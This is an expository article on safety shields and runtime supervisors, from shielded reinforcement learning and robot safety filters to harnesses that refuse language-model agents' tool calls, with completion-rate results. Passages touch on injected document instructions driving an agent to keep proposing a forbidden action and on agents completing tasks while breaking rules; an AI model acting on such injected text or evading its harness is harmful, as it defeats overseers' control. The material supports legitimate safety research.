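Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a shield by solving a game between the agent and its environment. In each round, the environment chooses what the agent observes, and the agent then chooses an action. A state of the game pairs a state of the safety rule with a state of a coarse model of the environment. The shield has to keep the agent in the winning region *W*, which contains every state from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. The algorithm starts with all the safe states and shrinks the set:

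*W*₀ = all safe states

*W*ᵢ₊₁ = the states in *W*ᵢ in which, for every observation, some action leads to a state in *W*ᵢ

The computation stops when a round removes no states, and the remaining states form the set *W*. The shield permits exactly the actions that lead to a state in *W*. It either gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from, now often called action masking, or lets the agent choose and replaces any unsafe choice.

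The paper's main example is a water tank that must never run dry or reach 100 litres. An open valve adds between 1 and 2 litres a second, and users draw up to 1 litre a second. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow could add 6 litres. At 94 litres, users might draw enough water to prevent an overflow, but this isn't guaranteed.

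If the model of the environment is correct, the shield forbids only the actions it must to keep the agent safe. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield "cannot deadlock", meaning that at least one action is always permitted. But the agent can still reach a state from which it can't finish its task. The algorithm for a nonblocking supervisor also removes states from which no final state is reachable, but the shield's algorithm does not. The game used to compute the shield doesn't include the agent's goal, which affects the agent only through the reward.

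### A safe move that seals off the goal

In the grid below, a robot starts in the north-west corner and has to reach the north-east corner. It moves one square at a time, north, south, east or west, and must not enter the water. The numbers are heights. The robot can step down any distance but can climb only one level at a time. This rule comes from the experiments in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012).

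| | West | Middle | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 3 (start) | 3 | 3 (goal) |
| South | 1 | 1 | 2 (water) |

Every dry square has a dry neighbour that the robot can move to, so the winning region consists of all five dry squares. Before the robot reaches the goal, the shield forbids only one move, from the southern middle square into the water.

If the robot steps south from either of the first two northern squares, it drops two levels and cannot climb back. The only way out of the low ground leads through the water. The robot can walk between the two low squares forever without taking an unsafe step.

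An untrained robot that chooses uniformly at random among the permitted moves never enters the water, but has only a one-in-five chance of reaching the goal. A nonblocking supervisor would also forbid both steps down, and the same robot would then reach the goal with probability 1. A learner rewarded for reaching the goal will eventually learn to stay on the high ground, but it may step down many times first, and somebody has to return it to the start each time.

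Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in simulations that could be restarted. In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting walls. In one grid it also had to avoid a moving opponent, and in the other it could not stay too long on a bomb. Only the unshielded learners received negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. In a driving simulation, the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed. In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield prevented all violations of the rules about oxygen and surfacing, and the score was no worse. The paper reports rewards for these tests, but not how often the agents finished.

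### Keeping the way back open

Moldovan and Abbeel had earlier studied machines that nobody can put back at the start, such as a rover on Mars. Most exploration algorithms of the time assumed ergodicity, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other. A rover in a crater or a crashed helicopter violates this assumption. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore restricted exploration to plans that preserve a way home. A plan is δ-safe if there is a return plan for which

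Pr(the agent gets home after a recall at time *T*) ≥ δ.

The recall can come at any moment, so *T* is random. The probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about the terrain.

The return plan must rely only on what the agent knows. If the way back could be either the upper or the lower path and a wrong guess is fatal, going out is unsafe, just as both gardens were unsafe when nobody knew which one was wet.

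Averaging over the possible worlds is also misleading. Suppose a slope is equally likely to be always climbable or never climbable. In the averaged model, each attempt succeeds with probability one half, so a rover that keeps trying is certain to climb it eventually. In reality, the rover has an even chance of never climbing it.

Deciding whether any δ-safe plan exists is NP-hard. Moldovan and Abbeel replaced the condition with a stricter one that a computer can handle, which guarantees safety but may rule out some good plans. They tested it on a simulated area of Mars, 2 km by 1 km, in which a rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. They measured exploration by how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain (its entropy) fell in 15,000 steps:

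| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| none | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The unrestricted rover soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious of the other rovers learned more than twice as much as it did. No plan could guarantee a return. A rover that used the averaged model did as badly as the unrestricted one, even with the requirement set at 0.98.

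*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combined a requirement that the rover be able to return with a separate safety rule, and tested both on a smaller patch of the same terrain, 120 by 70 metres. Without the return requirement, the rover quickly reached a place with no safe path to its next target. The full method explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach.

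If the goal is reachable from home, an agent that can always return home can always still finish. In the grid above, requiring the agent to keep a way home forbids the same two steps as a nonblocking supervisor. But the two requirements differ when finishing is irreversible. If the goal were at the bottom of the drop, an agent that had to keep a way home would not enter the drop.

### When every action carries some risk

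In Pac-Man, the player collects food while ghosts chase it. If the ghosts' moves are uncertain, almost every action carries some risk, and a shield that allowed only actions certain to be safe might have to forbid them all. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) instead estimates the risk of each action over a limited number of steps. In most of its Pac-Man tests, shielded learners won more often than unshielded ones. With three or four ghosts, however, a ten-step horizon was too short to keep the player from being surrounded before it could finish. The shield still kept it from being caught often enough to raise its score.

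Computing such a shield for every state in advance can take too long. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) instead computes it while the agent is running. As the agent carries out one decision, the shield analyses the states where the agent may have to make its next decision.

A limit on each action's risk does not limit the total. Moldovan and Abbeel had pointed out that the same risky action can be acceptable once but not if the agent keeps repeating it, so a list of forbidden actions is not enough. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) solves this with a risk allowance *q* that changes during the run. If *x*ₐ is the probability that the agent chooses action *a*, and α(*s*′) is the allowance it will have in the next state *s*′, its choice must satisfy

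Σₐ *x*ₐ Σₛ′ P(*s*, *a*, *s*′) α(*s*′) ≤ *q*.

The average allowance after the action must therefore not exceed the present one. Each new allowance must also be at least a computed bound on the lowest risk achievable from that state, so the agent cannot commit to more safety than is possible. The condition does not refer to the goal, and the paper's experiments compare safety and reward, not completion rates.

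The same division of labour appears in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which presents a tool that builds shields for small grid worlds. In one, an agent on slippery ground must reach a goal without falling into lava. In the other, it must escape an opponent. The tool computes the shields only from the probabilities of falling into the lava or being caught. The learner receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and must find the way itself. Under a shield designed for the worst possible opponent, it quickly learned to reach the goal.

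### A backup plan at every step

Robots and vehicles have continuous positions and speeds, so it is hard to compute the whole winning region. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) instead uses a predictive safety filter. The filter permits the learner's proposed action only if it can find a backup plan that begins with that action, violates no constraint and ends in a known safe set within *N* steps. Otherwise, it applies the closest action for which it can find such a plan. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains that the safe set can be small and simple because the planning extends safety to every state from which the system can reach that set within *N* steps without violating a constraint.

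Recursive feasibility means that whenever the filter permits an action, it can also find a plan at the next step. Without this property, the filter would be useless. Suppose first that the model is exact and the safe set is invariant, meaning that from any state in the set some action keeps the system there.

1. The filter has a plan of *N* actions that ends in the safe set.
2. It applies only the first action, which brings the system to the second state of the plan.
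3. The remaining *N* − 1 actions still lead from there to the safe set without violating a constraint.
4. Because the safe set is invariant, the filter can add one more action that keeps the system inside it. This gives a new plan of *N* actions.
5. A plan therefore exists at the next step too and, by repetition, at every later step.

A cart must not pass a barrier. Each second it chooses a speed within 1 metre per second of its last one and holds it for the whole second. The safe set is "standing still", and plans have four steps. The cart is 6 metres from the barrier, moving at 2 metres per second, and the learner proposes 3. The filter permits this because it finds the plan 3, 2, 1, 0, which stops the cart exactly at the barrier. A second later the cart is 3 metres away and the learner proposes 4. No safe plan begins with 4, so the filter falls back on the rest of the old plan plus one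 more second of standing still (2, 1, 0, 0) and applies 2.

*Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) proves recursive feasibility for linear systems with an invariant safe set. Wabersich and Zeilinger don't require the set to be invariant. Their system may leave it, provided that a local controller keeps the system within the constraints from then on. The filter may then fail to find a full-length plan, in which case it looks for a plan one step shorter each time, until it finds a full-length one again or the local controller takes over. If the model has to be learned from data, the filter plans with tighter constraints to allow for model error, and it guarantees safety only with a chosen probability.

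A backup plan shows that the agent can abandon its task safely. A cart stopped at the barrier always has a valid plan, which is to stay still. But if it cannot reverse and has already passed the siding with the delivery point, it will never arrive. In Wabersich and Zeilinger's own test, the learner had to swing a pendulum upright without letting it go more than 5 degrees past the top. The safe set was the pendulum hanging almost straight down, so every backup plan led away from the goal. The learner violated the constraints without the filter, but with it succeeded after eight attempts, about 30 seconds of experience, without a violation.

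The safe set would also protect completion if the agent could safely reach the goal from every state in it, because the agent could always follow its backup plan and then continue to the goal. Such a set might include a charging station at the depot, but not a parking place at the end of a one-way track, which the agent could not leave. The conservative lookahead supervisor uses the same induction, but its plans end with the task finished.

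*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) simplifies the search for a safe recovery by fixing the backup behaviour, such as braking, in advance. The shield permits the learned action if the backup could still recover from the next state, and otherwise uses the backup. This interrupts the task without regard to progress. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore lets a planner choose the recovery based on the rewards earned during it and an estimate of later rewards. For example, the agent can recover by going round an obstacle. The recovery may pass only through states from which the original backup would work, so the guarantee still covers only safety.

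Such a shield can stop an agent from finishing a task that is safe to complete. Suppose a robot's backup behaviour is to turn round, and it has to drive through a corridor too narrow for that. A shield that checks only the next step will not let it enter, although driving straight through would be safe. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) compare this shield with one called gatekeeper, which looks for the longest time that the robot can follow its own controller before switching to the backup. Gatekeeper finds that the robot can turn round at the far end, so it lets the robot in. They prove that gatekeeper also lets the controller act wherever the one-step shield does.

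Kim and colleagues point out that many filters with a backup behaviour are too cautious because they judge safety by whether the backup would work. These filters may overrule the robot's own controller even when letting it continue would be safe.

### Robots that stop in front of obstacles

Many robots use a filter that needs less computation, based on a control barrier function, which measures how far the robot is from violating a constraint. At each moment, the filter limits how fast this measure may fall and applies the permitted command closest to the controller's. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that the robot can stop at a point other than its goal and stay there.

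Robots get stuck partly because the filter chooses the safe command closest to the controller's. Suppose a robot touches a flat wall and its goal is directly behind it. The controller commands 1 metre per second straight ahead. Stopping differs from this command by 1, whereas moving sideways at the same speed differs by √2, about 1.4. The filter therefore stops the robot, although a sideways move might have taken it round the wall. The controller then repeats the same command, and the robot stays where it is.

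*Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025), which reports tests of a filter on four-legged and humanoid robots, describes such deadlocks as a limitation of all non-predictive safety filters. The usual remedy is a navigation layer that steers the robot away from places where it would get trapped.

A safety filter that looks ahead can still leave a robot stuck. In *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026), the filter tries out many sequences of actions 20 steps ahead. The simulated robot's controller heads for the goal and ignores obstacles. The robot got round the obstacles and reached the goal with one method of choosing the sequences, but got stuck with another, in which the sequences could converge on an unfavourable direction.

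The robot may also keep moving without making progress. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports that robot arms with a fixed plan for grabbing or wiping tended to jitter in front of an obstacle and not finish. In a block-stacking task, a filter usually succeeded in enforcing the order in which the arm picked up the blocks, but the arm often failed to build the stack. In most of these failures, the filter had pushed the gripper into a position from which it could no longer grasp the block, and the controller had no instructions for recovering.

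### What filters cost, and what they save

Tests on real robots show that a safety filter can lower or raise the completion rate. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) used a robot hand that had to turn objects to a series of target positions without dropping them. One learned policy worked from the object's measured state and another from depth images. The table gives the percentage of targets reached:

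| Policy | Tolerance | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | coarse | 95.2 | 91.5 |
| State | precise | 75.6 | 67.2 |
| Depth images | coarse | 71.8 | 66.7 |
| Depth images | precise | 38.3 | 31.8 |

The filter made individual targets harder to reach, which was expected because it had no information about the target and received no reward for reaching it. But the hand also dropped objects less often and reached more targets before each drop. The hand can't reach any more targets once it drops the object, so the filter prevented one kind of dead end in this case.

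In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), adding a learned safety filter to a delivery robot's planner improved completion. With either of two filters, the robot got through all ten random arrangements of obstacles, while the best planner without a filter completed seven. The robot always drove forward at constant speed, so it could not stop in front of an obstacle.

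An unchanged completion rate can conceal a change in how the robot fails. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) studied robot arms near moving hazards, controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. A shield reduced collisions from 65.62% of episodes to 27.27%, while task success went from 62.93% to 61.38%. The difference in task success was not statistically significant, though the test was also unable to show that the two rates were equivalent. Together with the rates of safe success, these figures give four possible outcomes, as percentages of episodes:

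| Outcome | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| Finished without a collision | 29.35 | 50.43 |
| Finished with a collision | 33.58 | 10.95 |
| Did not finish, no collision | 5.03 | 22.30 |
| Did not finish, collision | 32.04 | 16.32 |

Episodes that were safe but unfinished became more than four times as common. The shield may not have caused all these failures, since some of the arms might have collided and failed without it. But a test that counted only collisions would record all these episodes as successes.

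### Shields that keep the goal within reach

A designer can include the agent's goal in the game used to compute the shield. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) does this with GR(1), a restricted form of temporal logic. A GR(1) specification requires the agent to obey its safety rules and reach each of its goals again and again, as long as the environment meets certain assumptions. Finding a winning strategy takes polynomial time, compared with doubly exponential time for full linear temporal logic.

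The winning region now contains only states from which the agent can guarantee achieving all its goals if the assumptions hold. The shield permits every action that obeys the safety rules and keeps the agent in this region. In the grid with the drop, it would forbid both steps south. Georgescu and colleagues prove that the agent always has a permitted action and can always achieve its goals, but the shield, like Zhu and De Giacomo's deferring strategy, lets the agent postpone a goal forever.

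The guarantee fails if an assumption is false. In the first test, a learner controls a pump in a mine. The pump must run after the water has been high and must be off after methane has been detected. The designer assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, one rule forbids switching the pump on and the other forbids leaving it off, so a mask that enforces both leaves no permitted action.

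Georgescu and colleagues' adaptive shield detects the false assumption, changes the rules while the system is running, and computes a new shield. The pump now has to run after high water only if there is no methane. They also required that high water always be cleared eventually. No shield can ensure this if methane may be present forever, so they had to add the assumption that two consecutive methane-free steps keep occurring.

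They trained the learners under the original assumption and then tested them in a mine that violated it. "Success" here means satisfying the repaired rules:

| Controller | Success in training | Success in the changed mine | Reward in the changed mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original rules | 100% | 0% | −821 |
| Fixed controller, repaired rules | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |
| Learner without a shield | 0% | 0% | −672 |
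| Learner with a fixed shield for both rules | 100% | 0% | −747 |
| Learner with the adaptive shield | 100% | 100% | −765 |

In states where the rules conflicted, the fixed shield let the learner's action through. Only the adaptive shield kept the learner within the repaired rules, and it slightly reduced the learner's reward.

Repair can also mean giving up part of the task. In a version of Seaquest, the submarine has to reach the depths where divers appear without running out of oxygen. When oxygen began to run out faster than the model assumed, the submarine could no longer safely reach some depths. The adaptive shield kept the oxygen rule and dropped only the goals that had become impossible. It had a 100% success rate on the remaining requirements, while shields based on the old oxygen model failed.

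*Follow the STARs* (2025) goes further and enforces progress towards the goal. Its shield works with an already trained policy. According to the paper, research on this setting had largely neglected goals. The shield uses a strategy template, a compact description of infinitely many winning strategies that also marks where the agent must eventually make progress. It monitors the run and can intervene if the agent keeps avoiding that progress. The operator can adjust the shield to push harder towards the goal or to give the policy more freedom. The method needs a known graph of the possible transitions, which a rover on unmapped ground does not have.

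## Language-model agents that can try again after a refusal

Most shields either give the learner a list of permitted actions or replace an unsafe choice automatically. A language model that works with software tools writes its next action as text, such as a request to delete a file. If the surrounding software refuses, the model receives an error message and can propose another action or repeat the same one. Each attempt requires another call to the model, which takes time and money. Gu and Zhu show that, because of these extra calls, a supervisor that forbids as little as possible can hinder an agent more than a stricter one.

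### Approvals and budgets as marks

Gu and Zhu place the supervisor in the harness, the software that carries out the tool calls a language model proposes. The harness executes a proposal only if it passes four checks:

1. The proposal names an action that the harness recognises.
2. A validator accepts its arguments, such as the recipient of a message.
3. The action is possible at this point in the workflow.
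4. The supervisor permits it.

The harness tracks the workflow with a Petri net, a model made of places, which hold marks, and transitions, which move them. (Most authors call the marks tokens, but that word has another meaning for language models.) A transition can fire only if its input places hold enough marks. Firing removes those marks and adds marks to the output places. The distribution of marks over the places, called the marking, serves as the agent's state.

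An approval is a mark. When a manager approves a deployment, a mark appears in the place "approved", and deploying removes it. At any moment,

marks in "approved" = initial marks + approvals − deployments.

Each approval adds a mark, and each deployment removes one. The number of marks cannot fall below zero, so an agent that starts with none can never deploy more often than managers have approved. This rule works for any number of approvals, whereas a finite automaton can count only up to a limit fixed in advance. If deploying checked for a mark without removing it, one approval would allow any number of deployments. A mark can also carry data, such as a digital fingerprint of the approved software, so that the agent cannot use the approval to deploy a different version.

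A budget works the same way. One place starts with, say, 20 marks, and each tool call removes one.

The agent's own tool calls, messages and memory writes are controllable. Tool results, human decisions, incoming messages and incidents are not.

### Why a budget rule can block the agent

A budget place stops a call only when no budget is left, so no supervisor could enforce the budget more permissively. But Gu and Zhu point out that it does not ensure nonblocking, because the budget may run out before the task ends. Suppose an agent has three calls. It must run a test and then deploy, and it may also read a log. If it reads the log twice, which the rules allow, it has one call left for two necessary steps and cannot finish.

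Gu and Zhu compute the supervisor in two steps, applying the removals used for finite automata to markings. The first step enforces only safety and would still let the agent read the log twice. The second step also requires that the agent can finish. By their Proposition 1, the result is the maximally permissive supervisor whenever a safe and nonblocking one exists. In the example, it lets the agent read the log once and refuses a second reading. The computation requires the set of markings the agent can reach to be finite.

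Suppose the test can fail and the agent must then repeat it. No supervisor can prevent the test from failing, so repeated failures can use up any budget, and no supervisor can ensure that deployment remains possible. The supervision can still be nonblocking if other endings count as final. Gu and Zhu include abstention, in which the agent stops without acting, and escalation, in which it hands the task to a human. Under this definition, an agent that can always finish may not always be able to do what the user asked.

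### What a refusal costs

In Ramadge and Wonham's theory, a forbidden action does not happen. Gu and Zhu instead assume that a refused agent keeps proposing until the harness admits something. In each round of their model, either an outside event occurs or the agent makes a proposal. An outside event adds nothing to a running total. A refused proposal adds 1 and leaves the marking unchanged, and an admitted proposal adds *c*, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. With *c* = 0 the total is the number of refusals, and with *c* = 1 it is the number of calls to the language model. The supervisor's intrusiveness is the expected total plus any penalty the designer assigns to a bad ending.

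The model rests on two assumptions about the agent. First, the agent is stationary, meaning that the probability that it proposes a given action depends only on the current marking and not on earlier refusals by the harness. Second, the agent does not know which actions the supervisor permits, because if it did, it could propose only those.

In their first example, an agent can go directly from the start to the goal or enter a room. From the room, it can go to the goal or cause a fault, which the specification forbids. The supervisor can refuse any of these four actions. At the start, the agent proposes entering the room with probability *a* and going directly to the goal with probability 1 − *a*. In the room, it proposes causing the fault with probability *b* and leaving for the goal with probability 1 − *b*.

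The room is safe and has a way out, so the maximally permissive supervisor lets the agent in and refuses only the fault. The first call therefore always succeeds. With probability *a* the agent is then in the room, where each call succeeds with probability 1 − *b*, so it needs 1/(1 − *b*) more calls on average. The expected number of calls is

1 + *a*/(1 − *b*).

A stricter supervisor, also safe and nonblocking, refuses to let the agent into the room. The agent then stays at the start until it proposes the direct route, which takes an average of

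1/(1 − *a*)

calls. For *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.9, the two supervisors compare as follows:

| | Supervisor permits the room | Supervisor refuses the room |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calls | 1 + 0.5/0.1 = 6 | 1/0.5 = 2 |
| Expected refusals | 4.5 | 1 |
| Probability of failure with a budget of 5 calls | 0.5 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.33 | 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03 |

Refused proposals count toward the agent's budget of five calls but do not change the marking. An agent that is allowed to enter the room fails if it enters on its first call and proposes the fault on the other four. Under the stricter supervisor, it fails only if it proposes the room on all five calls. The two-step computation does not detect either failure.

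As *b* approaches 1, the expected number of calls grows without limit under the maximally permissive supervisor but stays at 2 under the stricter one. An agent might keep proposing the fault if a document it has read contains repeated instructions to do so. On average, the stricter supervisor leads to fewer calls whenever *b* is greater than *a*, but to fewer refusals only if *b*(2 − *a*) > 1. For example, when *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.6, it reduces the average number of calls by 0.25 but increases the average number of refusals by 0.25.

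### When to refuse a harmless action

Gu and Zhu derive a general rule for such decisions. Let *J*(*M*) be the lowest expected cost of finishing from marking *M* under any safe and nonblocking supervisor. Suppose the maximally permissive supervisor would permit an action that leads from *M* to *M*′. By their Theorem 2, the least intrusive supervisor should refuse it if

*c* + *J*(*M*′) > 1 + *J*(*M*).

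The left side is the cost of admitting the action and finishing from there, and the right side is the cost of refusing it and letting the agent try again. If the designer counts calls (*c* = 1), the supervisor refuses any action that would leave the agent needing more calls to finish than it needs now. In the example, the agent needs 10 calls to finish from the room but 2 from the start, so the supervisor keeps it out.

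When several supervisors tie for the lowest cost, this rule gives the most permissive one. The rule only removes permissions from a supervisor that is already safe, so the result is safe even if the designer misjudges what the agent will propose. A bad estimate can still make the agent use many more calls. If the designer believes that *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.99, the rule closes the room. If the true values are *a* = 0.99 and *b* = 0.01, the agent then needs 100 calls on average, compared with 2 if the room had been open.

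### When an agent that can finish will finish

Nonblocking supervision leads to completion with probability one if chance keeps every way forward open. Gu and Zhu state what this requires of a stationary agent. At every unfinished marking that survives the two-step computation,

- the agent proposes each action that the maximally permissive supervisor permits with a probability above zero,
- when the environment moves, each possible outside event has a probability above zero, and
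- the environment sometimes moves if an event is possible, and the agent sometimes gets a turn if that supervisor permits any of its actions.

The supervisor must also allow at least one of the agent's actions whenever no outside event is possible. Under these conditions, a supervisor is nonblocking if and only if the agent finishes with probability one.

A language model may not meet the first condition because, as Gu and Zhu note, it may repeat the refused call every time or abandon the task. Unlike their safety result, this result depends on how the agent behaves.

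In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) gave customer-service tasks to two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, and found that some agents got stuck. In two of the three set-ups, the same model also acted as a verifier that could refuse a proposed action up to three times in a row. Over 95% of the 2,414 sequences of refusals consisted of a single refusal, so the model usually found an acceptable proposal on the next attempt. But in 28 episodes the verifier refused three times and gave the same reason each time. Sah and colleagues conclude that further attempts would not have helped. The models always chose the most likely next word, so repeated proposals were not due to chance.

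### A rollout that nobody can stop

The largest example in the paper is an agent that releases software. It plans a patch, runs tests and a security scan in either order, and asks a human to review the result. If the reviewer approves, the agent starts a rollout, which puts the new version into service. An incident can freeze releases at any time, and no version may go live during a freeze. A run ends when the new version is live or the release is abandoned.

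In the simplest design, the supervisor can refuse to let the agent start a rollout, but it cannot stop the deployment system from completing one that has started. If an incident freezes releases after the start, the version may still go live. The first step of the computation therefore removes every marking with a rollout under way, so every safe supervisor has to refuse all rollouts. If the test results and the human review are also uncontrollable, no supervisor is both safe and nonblocking, because a reviewer may give an approval that the agent can never use.

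Gu and Zhu solve this by splitting the rollout into two phases. The deployment system first brings the new version to a staging area, where it is ready but not live. A separate action, "publish", then puts it into service. The supervisor can refuse to publish during a freeze and permit it when the freeze is over. They compared five versions of the design:

| Rollout | Supervisor can stop completion | Abort available | Freezes can end | Agent can deploy |
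|---|---|---|---|---|
| One phase | yes | no | no | no |
| One phase | yes | yes | no | no |
| One phase | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| One phase | no | yes | yes | no |
| Two phases | no | yes | yes | yes |

If freezes never end, an incident can make an approval useless, so the supervisor in the first two versions prevents the approval. The third version would not work in practice, because it depends on the supervisor stopping a rollout that the deployment system is already completing. A designer who assumed this was possible would conclude that the one-phase rollout was safe.

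The release agent also gives the threshold rule something to decide. Suppose that after the tests, but before the scan, the agent asks to deploy with probability *h* instead of proposing the scan. It has no approval, so the harness refuses each time. In the paper's model, the agent otherwise proposes a useful next step with probability 0.85 and is equally likely to begin with the tests or the scan. Making it scan first costs about 1.2 extra refusals, because the harness turns down the tests until the agent proposes the scan. In return, this saves

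½ (*h*/(1 − *h*) − 3/17)

refusals between the two checks. The saving exceeds the cost when *h* is above 43/60, or about 0.72. At *h* = 0.9, scanning first saves 3.2 refusals per run overall. If premature requests are equally likely after either check, the order does not matter and the rule leaves it free. Gu and Zhu chose these probabilities as an illustration and did not measure them on a language model.

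### Only safety carries over to the running system

The Petri net is a model, and the harness supervises a real system. By Theorem 1 of the paper, a supervisor that is safe in the net also keeps the real system safe, under four assumptions:

- The net starts in a marking that matches the real situation.
- Every step of the real system has a matching change, or no change, in the net.
- The forbidden markings cover everything that is unsafe in reality.
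- No consequential action and no relevant outside event bypasses the harness.

Gu and Zhu do not claim that nonblocking transfers in this way, and these assumptions would not support that claim. They ensure that whatever happens in reality also happens in the net. Nonblocking also requires that when the net contains a way to finish, the real system can follow it. Suppose the supervisor permits "publish", but the deployment service has shut down for good, or the validator rejects every version of the request that the model writes. The agent can still finish in the net but not in reality. The harness can also stop a task if it observes an event that matches nothing in the net. It then admits no further actions and calls a human, putting safety ahead of completion.

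The paper's own test did not use a language model either. A script proposed the actions in 10,000 runs at each setting, and the harness refused about 1.5 premature but otherwise legitimate actions per run. Every run completed its task because the script always went on to the next correct step after a refusal.

### Completion rates under runtime rules

Several research groups have measured how often language models complete tasks when software can refuse their actions. The results show how agents respond to refusals, but they do not test Gu and Zhu's theorems, because the software enforces written rules or a verifier's judgement and never computes a nonblocking supervisor.

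In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) translated the service policies of an airline and a shop into logical rules. Their monitor checks each tool call against these rules and explains any refusal to the agent. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer. Each model attempted 50 airline and 114 retail tasks four times with the rules and four times without. The agents always had the policy in their instructions, so the comparison measures only the effect of enforcing it.

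Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, used four small hand-written checks on the same airline tasks. Each check reads the database before a change and refuses it if it would break a particular rule, for example by cancelling an ineligible ticket. Sah and colleagues used an earlier version of the benchmark, with a language model as the verifier.

Palumbo and colleagues also compared three kinds of restriction on 97 tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, with GPT-4o as the agent. A tool filter gives the agent only the tools that seem necessary for the user's request. Provenance rules check whether an action and its target can be traced to the user or another trusted source. An information-flow rule blocks every consequential action once the agent has read untrusted content.

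The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. For Sah and colleagues, it compares a plain agent with one whose verifier knew the policy.

| Source | Tasks and agent | Without restriction | With restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palumbo and colleagues | Airline, three models | 74.7 | 81.5 |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Retail, three models | 86.3 | 87.4 |
| Reddy and colleagues | Airline, GPT-4o mini | 29.6 | 42.0 |
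| Reddy and colleagues | Airline, GPT-5.2 | 61.2 | 71.6 |
| Sah and colleagues | Airline, GPT-OSS-20B | 22.7 | 23.3 |
| Sah and colleagues | Airline, GLM-4-9B | 28.7 | 25.3 |
| Sah and colleagues | Retail, GPT-OSS-20B | 21.2 | 21.5 |
| Sah and colleagues | Retail, GLM-4-9B | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Office work, tool filter | 83.7 | 73.4 |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Office work, provenance rules | 83.7 | 62.5 |
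| Palumbo and colleagues | Office work, information-flow rule | 83.7 | 33.2 |

Refusals can raise the completion rate in customer service because a forbidden action often ruins the task. The benchmark compares the final database with the correct one, so an agent that wrongly cancels a ticket fails. In 78% of the failures that Reddy and colleagues observed with GPT-4o mini, the final database was wrong and no tool had returned an error message. The improvement they found for this model appeared again in a second test with 15 new attempts per task. They did not repeat the test with GPT-5.2, and they call the result for that model only suggestive. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports no significant effect from its own checks on τ²-bench.

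In the office tasks, the restrictions block legitimate work. For example, a user may ask the agent to read an email from a stranger and act on it, which the information-flow rule prevents. Both sets of rules cut the success rate of attacks on the agent from 14.1% to below 1%, but the agent finishes almost twice as many tasks under the provenance rules.

### Failures with and without a refusal

A change in completion rate does not measure how many failures the refusals caused, but Palumbo and colleagues report enough detail on the customer-service trials to limit how many they could have caused. The number of failed trials below is calculated from their success rates.

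| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Trials under the rules | 600 | 1,368 |
| Failed trials | 111 | 172 |
| Failed trials with at least one refusal | 16 | 23 |
| Failed trials without a refusal | 95 | 149 |

Refusals can therefore have caused at most about one in seven failures. The true share is probably smaller, because agents also failed often on the same tasks without the rules. For airline task-model pairs where the monitor refused something, the completion rate was 38.6% without the rules and 69.7% with them. In retail, the rates were 74.0% and 82.3%. Where the monitor refused nothing, the rates with and without the rules hardly differed.

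These agents also recovered quickly. In trials with at least one refusal, the monitor refused an average of 1.4 calls in the airline tasks and 1.2 in retail. By comparison, an agent in the room with *b* = 0.9 in Gu and Zhu's example receives nine refusals on average before it leaves. The rules raised the average cost of a trial by less than 4%.

The small models did worse after trouble of any kind. Across the 1,980 episodes with a verifier, Sah and colleagues found these completion rates:

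| What happened in the episode | Completed |
|---|---|
| No refusal and no tool error | 21.3% |
| Refusals only | 18.7% |
| Tool errors only | 13.1% |
| Both | 7.7% |

Refusals alone are associated with a small drop in success, and tool errors with a larger one. The refusals and errors may not have caused these drops, since difficult tasks may produce more refusals, errors and failures. The agents with a verifier made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls as the plain agents, but this includes separate calls for planning and checking, so it overstates how many calls the refusals added. After a third refusal in a row, the harness let the last proposal through. Counting those episodes as failures would have changed the outcome of only one.

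Agents in this study could also complete a task while breaking rules. With the verifier, GPT-OSS-20B completed 21.5% of its retail tasks, but only 0.6% without breaking a rule. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, likewise concludes that blocking unsafe actions does not by itself ensure that agents complete their tasks safely.

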